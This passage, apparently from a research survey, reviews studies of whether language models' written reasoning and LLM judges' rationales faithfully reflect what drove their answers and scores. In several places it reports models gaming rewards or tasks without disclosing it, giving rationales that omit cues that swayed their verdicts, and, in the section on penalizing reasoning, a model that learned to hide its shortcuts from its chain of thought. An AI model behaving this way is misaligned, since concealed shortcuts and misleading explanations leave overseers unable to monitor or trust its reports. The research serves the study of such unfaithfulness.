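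After the rubric, the judges' original attribute comparisons also predicted their choices less well, by about 3 percentage points in each case. The rubric may have changed how the judges saw the responses as well as what they valued.

The rubric named the criteria but left the judge to decide their relative importance. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a judge that reads "accuracy: 50%" gives accuracy half the weight.

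### Asking a model for its weights

A judge may also state its own weights, for instance by writing that accuracy mattered most. A match between this statement and the implied weights could come from guesswork, since anyone can guess that accuracy matters in a history essay. Similarly, outsiders who had not seen a job applicant's file guessed what had influenced its readers. A mismatch is ambiguous too, because the regression may be wrong.

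In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by choosing the weights and training them into the models. They gave each of 100 invented decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker. The training examples never mentioned the weights.

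Suppose Macbeth's weights are 40 for floor space and −80 for ceiling height, leaving aside the other three attributes. With each attribute scaled from 0 to 1, a large condo with high ceilings might score 40 × 0.9 − 80 × 0.7 = −20. A small one with low ceilings might score 40 × 0.3 − 80 × 0.2 = −4. Macbeth therefore chooses the small condo, a choice few people would have predicted.

After training, the models made new choices, from which the researchers estimated the weights they were now using. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighted each attribute. The results are correlations:

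| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights implied by choices vs. weights trained in | .84 | .87 |
| Reported weights vs. implied weights | .54 | .50 |
| The same, after training on examples of correct reports | .74 | .75 |
| Original model's reports vs. the trained model's implied weights | .10 | −.01 |

This test is stronger than regression alone because the weights are known. The first row confirms that the regression roughly recovers the weights the researchers put in. The last row rules out common sense as the main explanation, since the original models had the same general knowledge and their reports were nearly uninformative. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their own answers, because they didn't see those answers when they reported.

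So the models had some knowledge of their weights, though a correlation of .54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation. For the extra training, the researchers gave the models correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. This training also improved reports about preferences the researchers had never trained, from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. That last test lacks the main safeguard against guessing, because a model's ordinary preferences may well be the ones common sense suggests.

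Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models were introspecting. Training a model to choose in a certain way may also have trained it to describe itself that way. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make the same point in their critique of introspection research, *Can LLMs Introspect?*, though they credit the study with strong controls against guessing from the prompt. A model may give an accurate report from stored knowledge about itself, without monitoring its decision. For example, a judge could correctly report that it usually gives accuracy half the weight, but give the same report for an essay where it overlooked accuracy entirely.

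A replication on open models shows that a model can learn to choose by a set of weights without learning to report them. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes on the same kind of task. All five learned to choose well, with correlations of about .9 between trained and implied weights. Only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report the weights. Two smaller models ended up reporting weights that correlated negatively with those their choices implied, so relying on their reports would have been worse than having no reports. The researchers have no explanation for this.

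Even the largest model could report its weights accurately only after it had largely learned them. At one point in training, its implied weights already correlated .82 with the trained weights, but its reported weights correlated only about .25 with its implied weights. Later in training, these correlations were .92 and .83, although no one had trained the model to report anything.

Atkinson and colleagues then looked for internal differences between models that report their weights accurately and models that don't. They made 32 pairs of models, training both models in a pair on the same choices by the same character. Both models chose well, but only one reported its weights accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two sets of estimates had an average similarity of .34 in the accurate reporters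 and .08 in the others, on a scale where 1 means identical. The researchers also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of their normal behavior.

This suggests that accurate reports draw on some of the same stored information as the choices. The scores of the two groups overlap, so the method can't certify an individual model. Shared information also doesn't answer the objection about monitoring, because in both studies the models chose and reported in separate conversations. Even an accurate report therefore describes how a model tends to choose, not what decided a particular case. The choices were also about things like condos, hotels and washing machines, with every attribute given as a number, which is rarely true of an essay.

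## How faithful is models' written reasoning in general?

The text a model writes while grading an essay might reveal that it overlooked accuracy in that essay, which a report of the weights it usually gives each criterion can't. Researchers call the steps a model writes out before its answer a *chain of thought*. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, produce them as separate *thinking text*, often thousands of words long, followed by a shorter answer for the user.

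Most studies of whether models' written reasoning is faithful use exam questions and puzzles, not grading. Researchers know the right answers, so they can plant a wrong one and see what the model writes about it.

### Hint tests and intervention tests

A *hint test* checks whether the reasoning leaves out something that changed the answer:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, say with B.
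2. The researchers ask the same question again, with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor believes the answer is C.
3. They keep the case only if the model switches to C.
4. They check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

The result is a mention rate:

mention rate = (answers that switched to the hinted option and whose reasoning mentions the hint) / (all answers that switched to the hinted option)

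If researchers add hints to 500 questions, 150 answers switch, and the reasoning for 60 of those mentions the hint, the faithfulness rate is 60/150 = 40%. Dividing by 500 would penalize the model for not mentioning hints it ignored. The formula doesn't count cases where the reasoning credits a hint that had no effect.

An *intervention test* changes the written reasoning but keeps the question the same. Researchers cut the reasoning short and make the model answer at once, or insert a mistake and let the model continue. Suppose a judge has written 4.0 + 1.8 + 1.8 and someone changes the 4.0 to 2.0. If the judge still gives a total of 7.6, the written sum may not have determined the total, or the judge may have noticed the mistake and corrected it without saying so. Researchers can also paraphrase the reasoning, which should leave the answer unchanged. If the answer changes, it depended on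 wording that a reader would consider incidental.

Reasoning can pass an intervention test and still fail a hint test. A judge influenced by an author's name might write favorable comments about the essay and base its score on them. Deleting the comments would change the score, so the reasoning would pass the intervention test, but it would fail the hint test because it never mentions the name.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the hint test to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that models adopted answers because of planted patterns or attributions to an authority, but didn't mention these in their reasoning. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut short, corrupted and paraphrased the reasoning of Claude models, and found that how much the reasoning affected the answer varied greatly by task. In 2025, Anthropic ran hint tests on reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint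 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, and reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

### Twelve open models

Young extended Anthropic's test to 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine developers. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, some at graduate level, once without a hint and once with each of six hints. Five hints were sentences or tags added to the question. The sixth moved the wrong option to the top of the list, and Young left it out of the mention rates because it changed only 186 answers.

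The other five changed 10,276 answers, about a third of those they could have changed. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained only 7% of the differences. The newer of the two DeepSeek models had a higher rate than the older one, as did the newer of the two Qwen models.

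DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated, and that the two studies used different standards for what counts as a mention. The two figures therefore don't show that the model became more faithful.

All of these hints pointed to wrong answers, which may make them more noticeable. Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 by Cornish and Rogers in which the reasoning acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A judge's reasoning could similarly omit a cue that happens to lead the judge to a reasonable score.

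### What counts as mentioning a hint?

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared several ways of deciding whether a text mentions a hint, using the same 10,276 cases. One method searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and sent only the texts without a match to a panel of three language models. Another asked Claude Sonnet 4 about every text and counted a mention only if the hint served as a reason for the answer.

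| Hint | Answers that switched | Mention rate, phrases plus panel | Mention rate, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A data tag contains this answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
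| **All five** | **10,276** | **82.6%** | **69.7%** |

The largest gap comes from texts which say that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis of the chemistry, the model also arrived at B. The phrase search counts that as a mention. Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't, because the text presents the professor's opinion as incidental and the analysis as the real reason. For the professor hint, the phrase search and panel accepted 883 cases that Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 2 that they did not.

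Young considers both readings defensible, but the stricter one is closer to what faithfulness means for shown work. The model had given a different answer before it saw the professor's opinion, so an explanation that attributes the answer to the chemistry alone probably misstates what decided it. The looser reading suits someone who only wants to know which cues to investigate, since any mention of the professor is enough to flag the opinion as a possible influence.

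The choice of method also changes which models rank highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve under the phrase search and panel, but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4. OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. These figures contradict the statement in *Lie to Me* that rankings are stable across the two methods.

Neither method was checked against human labels, so their error rates are unknown. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes judged leniently. For example, it accepted a text that called an answer consistent with "the expected format" as a reference to the data tag. Young also reports an overall rate of 74.4% for the phrase search without the panel, but the rates for the five hints imply about 82%.

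When a model doesn't mention a hint, its reasoning may sometimes still be faithful, because the answer may have switched by chance. Young asked each question without a hint only once, which isn't enough to rule this out. Moving the wrong option to the top of the list changed 186 of 5,976 answers. If that reordering had no real effect, a similar number of the 650 answers that switched after the "you gave this answer before" hint may also have switched by chance. Excluding 186 answers that didn't mention the hint would raise the mention rate for this hint from 36% (231/650) to 50% (231/464).

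A further objection, which Young attributes to Zaman and Srivastava, is that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. A hint might prompt a model to look harder at option C, find an argument for it and choose C because of that argument. The text would then describe how the model reached the answer but omit why it looked harder at C. That omission still matters to someone who wants to know whether an author's name affected a grade.

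Different kinds of test don't agree well either. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on five collections of reasoning labeled faithful or unfaithful. For Qwen3's reasoning, cutting the text short and checking the answer averaged 61% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model that read the text got 57%, so reading a chain of thought, even carefully, is evidently a weak way to tell whether it is faithful. The paper's own detector, which uses the model's internal activations, got 75%, but it was trained on labeled examples.

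### Thinking text and final answers

A student who receives a grade normally sees the judge's final answer, not its thinking text. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, used the same twelve models and searched the two texts separately for words related to the hint. The table divides up 10,506 answers that followed a hint:

| | Final answer mentions it | Final answer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
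| **Thinking text mentions it** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Thinking text doesn't** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In more than half the cases, hint-related words appeared only in the thinking text. GPT-OSS-120B was the extreme case, with such words in 93% of its thinking texts and in none of its 819 final answers. For Qwen3.5-27B, they appeared only in the thinking text in just 20% of cases.

The type of hint also affected where models mentioned it. When they followed the professor, they mentioned the professor in both the thinking text and the final answer in 58.8% of cases. When they followed an answer obtained without permission, they mentioned it only in the thinking text in 62.7% of cases. Young suggests that training may be responsible. Rewards for correct answers may leave useful remarks about the hint in the thinking text, while they drop out of the final answer because they would look suspicious there.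 The study doesn't test this explanation.

The word search probably exaggerates the gap because it counts words that also appear in ordinary scientific reasoning, such as "consistent" for the "you gave this answer before" hint and "source" for the data tag. Thinking text is much longer than the final answer, so it is more likely to contain such a word by accident. For the "you gave this answer before" hint, the search matched at least 72% of thinking texts, while Claude Sonnet 4 found a real acknowledgment in 36%.

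The count also treats all answers that don't mention the hint alike. An answer that only states "C" misleads no one, but one that gives three chemical reasons for C, after thinking text that relied on the professor, gives the reader a false account of how the model chose it. A judge's rationale is closer to the second case because its purpose is to explain the score.

### Rewarding only the answer

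Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, whatever the reasoning says. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether such training makes the answer depend on the reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 40 kinds of puzzle and mathematics problem, and measured dependence by cutting the reasoning short at every point:

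importance = (1/T) × [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

T is the length of the reasoning in tokens (words or pieces of words), and pₖ is the probability that the model gives its final answer if the reasoning stops after k tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probabilities differ and is 0 when they are equal.

On a question with four options, a model might be guessing for the first half of its reasoning (p = 0.25) and certain for the second half (p = 1). JS is then 0.55 at each point in the first half, using base-2 logarithms, and the importance is about 0.27. If the model is already 90% sure before it has written anything useful, and becomes certain only at the end, the importance is about 0.05.

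Importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and it ended below 0.1 on 18. Yu and colleagues conclude that when importance is close to zero, the model had effectively decided on its answer before it began to reason. The measure alone doesn't establish this. A model that could only guess until it found the answer a tenth of the way through its text, then repeated that answer for the rest, would also score about 0.05, even though it needed the first tenth to find the answer.

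A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained other copies of the model to answer immediately, without reasoning. They also measured *sufficiency*, which is whether another language model gives the same answer when it sees only the reasoning as when it also sees the question. On tasks where importance and sufficiency had both ended below 0.15, the models trained to reason were about 5 percentage points less accurate than those trained to answer immediately. On the other tasks, they were 18 points more accurate. So the model could do without reasoning on the tasks where the measures indicated that it contributed little.

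In one task, the model had to apply a series of operations to a grid of numbers. Training improved its accuracy, but its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate grids. In geometry problems, training instead led it to write out slopes and line equations, and its answers depended more on them.

Where the reasoning had lost importance, the model had apparently made little use of it partly because the reasoning was poor. For eight of these tasks, the researchers first trained the model on worked reasoning from a stronger model, then applied the same reward for correct answers. With 64 worked examples, the reasoning's importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05. With the larger sets of examples, accuracy rose from around 30% to between 50 and 63%.

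Adding importance to the reward also made the answers depend more on the reasoning, with little change in accuracy. A model could earn this reward by becoming less certain whenever its reasoning is interrupted, but sufficiency also rose, which suggests the reasoning texts did improve.

### When the answer needs the text

A model can do only a limited amount of computation before each word it writes, so for a long calculation it has to write down intermediate results and use them later. Those results constrain the answer. But a model can follow a professor's opinion without writing anything, and any reasoning it writes in that case is much less constrained.

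Hint tests mostly measure the less constrained kind of text, because a model can easily copy the suggested option even when the question is hard. A low rate of mentioning the hint therefore doesn't show that a model's written steps are equally unreliable when it needs them to do a calculation.

Young notes that METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that thinking text can be informative even when it is unfaithful. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) supports this with evidence from a leading reasoning model in training. GPT-4o was much better at detecting when that model had gamed its coding tasks if it could read the chain of thought than if it saw only the actions and outputs. The chain of thought sometimes stated outright how the model intended to get around the task.

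When a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint, the chance that the hint changed the answer depends partly on how often the reasoning mentions hints that the model ignored, which hint tests leave out. In *Lie to Me*, the five hints changed 34% of answers, and the reasoning failed to acknowledge the hint in 30% of those. If the reasoning never mentioned ignored hints, the lack of a mention would lower the chance that the hint had changed the answer from 34% to 14%. If it mentioned half of them, the chance would fall only to 24%. The chain of thought can be useful evidence in both cases, but neither figure is low enough to rule out the hint's influence.

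Written steps can be unfaithful even when a task requires them. Claude 3.5 Haiku couldn't calculate the cosine of a large number without a calculator, so it worked backward from the suggested answer. Steps constrain an answer only when the model can carry them out. A larger model, or the same model after more training, may also be able to do the task without writing the steps down.

The calculation is the part of a scoring sheet most likely to need written steps. GPT-4o solved far more equation-based medical problems when it wrote out its working, and judges almost stopped breaking the strict Pareto rule when they reasoned first. Scoring a criterion depends less on written steps. Decision models, which write no text, score criteria about as accurately as inexpensive language models. A judge can probably give an essay a 6 for clarity immediately and then write reasons that fit the score. A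 criterion that requires counting, such as whether the essay names five causes of a war, may constrain what the judge writes more.

Uncertainty may also make reasons less trustworthy. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, mapped which earlier steps each step of a chain of thought logically needs. They then measured how much the model's predictions also depended on earlier text outside those steps:

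unfaithful share = dependence on text outside the needed steps / total dependence on earlier text

On a scoring sheet, the total should depend only on the three weighted scores. If an admiring remark in the first line also affected the total, that influence would count toward the unfaithful share. In mathematics problems and questions that combine several facts, final answers that relied more on text that should not affect them consistently came with greater uncertainty. They were not consistently less accurate, so checking the answers would not have revealed this reliance. If the same holds for grading, a judge's reasons are least reliable when it is unsure whether to give a 6 or a 7, which is also when students are most likely to dispute the grade.

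### Penalizing what the model writes

If a chain of thought shows that a model is taking shortcuts, meaning ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended, an obvious response is to penalize such text in training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, estimates the effect of training that puts direct pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning. Google analyzed a small training run of this kind that was not part of any released model.

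Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

At the start, the model mentioned 89 of every 100 shortcuts in its reasoning. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26% as their signs, there were roughly 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the model mentioned 80 of them. Undisclosed shortcuts would have quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while disclosed ones fell by only about 10%. So most of the 61% drop came from the model writing less about its shortcuts, not from taking fewer of them. Someone tracking only the wording would have seen a large improvement while the behavior got worse.

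In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, such words stayed about as frequent, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop. Training a judge by penalizing every rationale that mentions the author's name would carry the same risk, because the name could disappear from the rationales and still affect the scores.

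## Do judges' reasons mention what moved the score?

In hint tests, researchers plant a wrong answer and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. This is harder with an essay or a story, which has no answer key, so researchers who test judges plant a label instead. They show the judge the same two texts twice, swapping the labels the second time, and check whether the winner changed and whether the judge's rationale mentions the label.

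### Swapping the labels

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested two judges with labels for date and source. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges and also used labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Both studies took 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit explanations of factual questions, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. The prompt gives the two texts and then a made-up sentence about each, for instance that Response 1 dates from 2025 and Response 2 from 1950.

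The studies report two measures:

verdict shift rate = share of pairs where the first text wins − the same share with the labels exchanged

cue acknowledgment rate = rationales that mention the label / all rationales

GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer was labeled 2025 and in 42 when it was labeled 1950, a shift of 30 points. None of its rationales mentioned a date.

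Both papers define the shift as the share of verdicts that flip, but their figures are net differences, the share that moved toward a label minus the share that moved away from it. If 35 of 100 verdicts moved toward the 2025 label and 5 moved away, the result would be 30 points, although 40 verdicts flipped. The net difference is arguably the better measure, because random changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out. With only 100 pairs, though, a shift of a few points could easily be chance. That weakens the claim that judges rank sources in the order expert, human, language model, unknown, since several steps in that ranking depend on shifts of 3 to 7 points.

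These are some of the results for date labels:

| Judge | Texts | Verdict shift | Rationales that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Factual answers | 30 points | 0% |
| Llama3-70B | Factual answers | 37 points | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Factual answers | 37 points | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | 29 points | 5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Stories | 31 points | 0% |
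| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 71 points | 0% |

These are all older models, from 2024 and 2025. On factual answers, the date shifted GPT-4o's and Qwen3-235B's verdicts about equally, but only Qwen3-235B's rationales mentioned it. On stories, Qwen3-235B's verdicts shifted almost as much, but its rationales hardly mentioned the date, so how often a model mentions a cue can vary with the task. Perhaps a recent date is easier to present as a reason for preferring a scientific explanation than for preferring a story.

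### What the acknowledgment rate leaves out

The prompt has the judge select a response first and then give a brief reason. A language model writes its output in order, so the written reason can't have affected the verdict. The papers sometimes call these reasons chain of thought, but the test covers only justifications written after the verdict. A model that reasoned before choosing might have mentioned the date in that reasoning, as models in Young's tests often mentioned hints.

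The acknowledgment rate also counts every rationale, including those for verdicts that the label didn't change. Qwen3-235B's 57% is 114 of 200 rationales. If the date changed the winner in 32 pairs, those pairs account for only 64 rationales, and all 114 mentions could be among the other 136. So we can't tell from the 57% whether Qwen3-235B acknowledged the date when it affected the verdict.

GPT-4o's 0% doesn't have this problem, because no subset of its rationales can contain a mention. But even fully faithful rationales wouldn't all mention the date, because it doesn't decide every verdict. When the labels change the winner, whichever text has the 2025 label wins both times, and one of those wins would presumably have happened without labels. So a shift of 30 pairs means that the date decided about 30 of the 200 verdicts, and fully faithful rationales from GPT-4o would have mentioned it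 about 15% of the time. For Claude 3 Haiku on stories, the figure would be about 35%, compared with an actual rate of 0%.

Gender labels produced shifts between −6 and +4 points, and no judge ever mentioned them. That silence is appropriate where a label has no effect, although *The Silent Judge* suggests that a faithful judge should have a high acknowledgment rate as well as a low shift rate. Qwen3-235B mentioned ethnicity labels in 46% of its rationales for factual answers, although its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. If those rationales gave ethnicity as a reason, they cited something that had little effect on average. They may only have repeated the label, and neither paper explains how it counted mentions.

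A judge may also have good reason to consider the date. An explanation from 1950 may well be outdated, and correctness is one of the criteria in the ELI5 prompt. But if the date decided the verdict, a rationale that doesn't mention it is still incomplete. For stories, it is harder to see why the date should count at all.

### Evidence first, verdict last

Tapwal and colleagues measured changes in verdicts and changes in explanations separately. They had five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compare 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries in a pair, so they differed little in quality. When two people checked 100 of the pairs, one called 94 of them ties and the other called 92 ties.

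The judges saw the pairs under five conditions:

- Blind: no labels.
- Truth: one summary has the label "LLM" and the other "TradML", meaning older software that extracts sentences from the document.
- Flip: the same labels, exchanged.
- Placebo: a label that sounds credible but says nothing about quality.
- Reveal-After: the judge decides with the flipped labels, then sees the correct ones and can change its verdict.

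The study also compared three procedures. In plain judging, the judge gives a verdict and a short explanation. The criterion-guided version adds the names of four criteria to the prompt. In *Proof-Before-Preference*, the judge first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations as evidence, and may not change them later. It then scores each criterion from the notes alone and adds up the scores to get a ranking.

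The table shows how the Truth labels changed the verdicts, with the range across the five judges:

| Procedure | Chose summary 1, no labels | Chose summary 1, labeled "LLM" | Ties, no labels | Ties, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 46–55% | 75–100% | 0% | 0% |
| Criterion-guided | 10–21% | 66–92% | 71–84% | 8–22% |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 3–9% | 4–9% | 82–94% | 83–93% |

Naming the criteria led judges to call most unlabeled pairs ties, but most of these ties disappeared once one summary was labeled "LLM". The criterion-guided prompt still asks for the verdict before the explanation, so the judge doesn't have to work through the criteria first. Under Proof-Before-Preference, the labels had almost no effect, and judges revised only 5 to 22% of their verdicts in the Reveal-After condition, compared with 76 to 85% under the other two procedures.

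The Flip results are hard to interpret because the appendix describes plain judges as following the misleading labels, while the main results count the same judges as unaffected by them.

The evidence on explanations is weaker. For cases where the verdict stayed the same, Tapwal and colleagues converted each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the explanations written with and without labels:

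drift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

Drift is 0 for identical explanations and 1 for opposite ones. The reported values are around 0.75 to 0.81, which would require an average cosine similarity of −0.5 or lower. Two English explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should be far more alike than that. The paper also defines the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, and the reported values may be that share instead.

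The study also measured how often an explanation's wording was closer to a description of the favored label than to that of the other label. The highest rate was about 0.43, for Mistral-7B. This doesn't show that the labels affected the wording, because there is no comparable measurement for explanations written without labels.

A test with padded summaries is easier to interpret. The researchers added redundant text to one summary in each pair to see whether judges would reward the length and describe it as "detail". The wording matched the cue in 15 to 26% of explanations under Proof-Before-Preference, 30 to 55% under plain judging and 48 to 70% under the criterion-guided version. A list of criteria may have given the judges more ways to praise the padding.

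### Is a stable judge a faithful one?

Tapwal and colleagues call stability under labels necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. It isn't sufficient because a judge that ignores every label could still score by word count and then write about accuracy.

Stability isn't necessary for faithfulness either. A judge that writes "I preferred B because an expert wrote it" fails the label test, but its rationale may be true. If so, it is a bad judge with faithful shown work, and a student could cite the rationale to appeal the grade.

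Most of the stability under Proof-Before-Preference also comes from ties. "Tie" is a good answer on these pairs because people gave it too. But a judge that always answered "Tie" would look even more stable, and the paper doesn't separately report how the procedure performs when one summary is better.

In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) built 100 pairs of answers that all reached the correct conclusion. In each pair, one answer had citations but lacked a step in its supporting evidence, and the other had complete evidence but no citations. Both annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer every time with an ordinary prompt. When told to put correctness first, it did so 71.5% of the time and called the rest ties, and with the strictest prompt it did so only 11% of the time. GPT-5.5 chose the complete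 answer 99% of the time under the correctness instruction and 2% under the strictest prompt. The judges were no longer rewarding citations, but they had also largely stopped reporting a real difference in quality. Proof-Before-Preference may not have this flaw, but we can't tell from near-identical summaries.

### Searching for unmentioned influences

A label test can find only the influences that researchers think to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for others:

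1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests attributes that might affect a decision.
2. For each attribute, a language model writes two versions of an application, one that emphasizes the attribute and one that removes or reverses it.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and explains its reasoning.
4. Another language model reads the reasoning wherever the two decisions differ. If more than 30% of these cases cite the attribute as a reason, the search drops it.
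5. A statistical test checks whether the decisions changed more often in one direction than in the other, allowing for the number of attributes tested.

Because step 4 looks only at changed decisions, it avoids the averaging problem in the label-swap studies.

The researchers ran the search on seven models in three tasks: hiring, loans and university admissions. Most of the unmentioned influences it found changed acceptance rates by 2 to 6 percentage points. Those involving gender always favored women, and those involving race or ethnicity always favored minority groups. The search also found influences that earlier manual studies had not covered, such as Spanish ability in hiring and a formal writing style in loan applications.

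Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debt as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

That percentage may understate how often the model disclosed religion's influence. The reported p-value implies that roughly 350 of 2,500 decisions changed, about 220 in favor of the minority religion and 130 against it. If the 130 were random variation, about as many of the 220 probably were too, which leaves about 90 decisions that religion changed. Around 43 of the 350 cases cited religion. If all of these were among the 90, the model disclosed religion's influence in nearly half the decisions it changed. Rerunning unchanged applications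 would help measure the random variation, but the study collected only one response per version.

To check the method, the researchers told a model to favor or penalize certain attributes, either secretly or openly. The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly dropped all 40 open ones.

Grok 4.1 Fast's responses mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models' responses did. For one attribute related to race, 67.5% of its ordinary responses mentioned the detail, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. But the search also counts dismissals as mentions, such as a Grok response that called a detail "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the detail affected the decision, dismissing it is less faithful than not mentioning it.

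In the study's one comparison, training a model to reason at length didn't make it more likely to mention what influenced its decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues tested QwQ-32B, which has this training, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model that doesn't, on loan decisions. The search dropped nearly the same share of attributes because the models had mentioned them (97.0% for QwQ-32B and 97.2% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct), and it found the same number of unmentioned influences in each.

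### Newer judges

It is unclear whether the gap has narrowed. Tests on 2026 models use different cues and measures, so their results can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 0%. These results suggest that newer judges often mention a conspicuous cue, though they may give it too much weight, and that they still don't mention subtler ones.

Zhao and colleagues added source titles and citation markers to one of two otherwise equivalent answers. On general-knowledge questions, the version with citations won 86% of the time with GPT-5.5 as judge, 51% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 47% with DeepSeek V4-Flash. Every audited rationale for such a win mentioned sources or citations, and the rationales typically described the answer as better supported or easier to verify. The added markers may make an answer easier to verify, but they don't make it better supported.

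The study also counted these words in rationales for ties, a comparison missing from the label-swap studies. They appeared in 16% of DeepSeek's tie rationales, 40% of Claude's and 96.5% of GPT-5.5's. A mention is therefore useful evidence that the citations affected the verdict when it comes from DeepSeek, but almost no evidence when it comes from GPT-5.5. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which measured acknowledgment on mathematics problems, similarly warns that a mention may reflect general caution, and that distinguishing this from acknowledgment of the bias would require matched trials without the bias.

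Some judges disclose an influence and still let it change their verdicts. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that can run code and inspect files to check an AI agent's work. The researchers added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the task. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied, then deferred to the expert and failed the work.

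In 67 to 75% of the wrong reversals by the two Claude judges, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the judge reached the right conclusion and then reversed its verdict to match the note. The other reversals involved invented evidence or a search that stopped too early. Three language models, including Opus 4.7 itself, classified the reversals. When a judge reverses a correct conclusion this way, someone who reads the full record can see that the verdict departs from the evidence. GPT-4o's rationales about dates never let a reader see this.

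Asking for evidence did little to prevent this. When Sonnet 4.6 had to cite a specific observation for each requirement, the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned fell from 18% to 16%. A one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews reduced that share to 5%, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%. Proof-Before-Preference relies on evidence in a similar way, though its judges must also score from their own notes, which might make the evidence harder to override.

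In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested models that judge speech quality, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. When they made a recording 6 decibels louder, the five judges that compare recordings preferred the louder version 58% of the time on average, counting a tie as half. One of these judges, UniSRM, never used words such as "loud" or "quiet" in the audited rationales. Across the study, judges mostly used general terms such as naturalness and intonation. They were better at mentioning repeated speech, which is easier to notice, but even the four that mentioned it most did so in only 6 to 28% of their rationales.

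Human listeners preferred the louder version too, 61% of the time. A louder recording may sound clearer, so a judge that writes "clearer" could be describing its impression correctly. But an engineer who reads that rationale would try to improve the speech, even though turning up the volume would have been enough to win.

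## Is the score settled before the reasons are written?

When a judge gives its score first, as in the label-swap studies, the written reasons can't have produced it. They may still be accurate, since the model may have based the score on the same points while reading the essay. When the reasons come first, they may have shaped the score, or the model may have already reached a score while reading and then written reasons that fit it.

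### Moving the reasons

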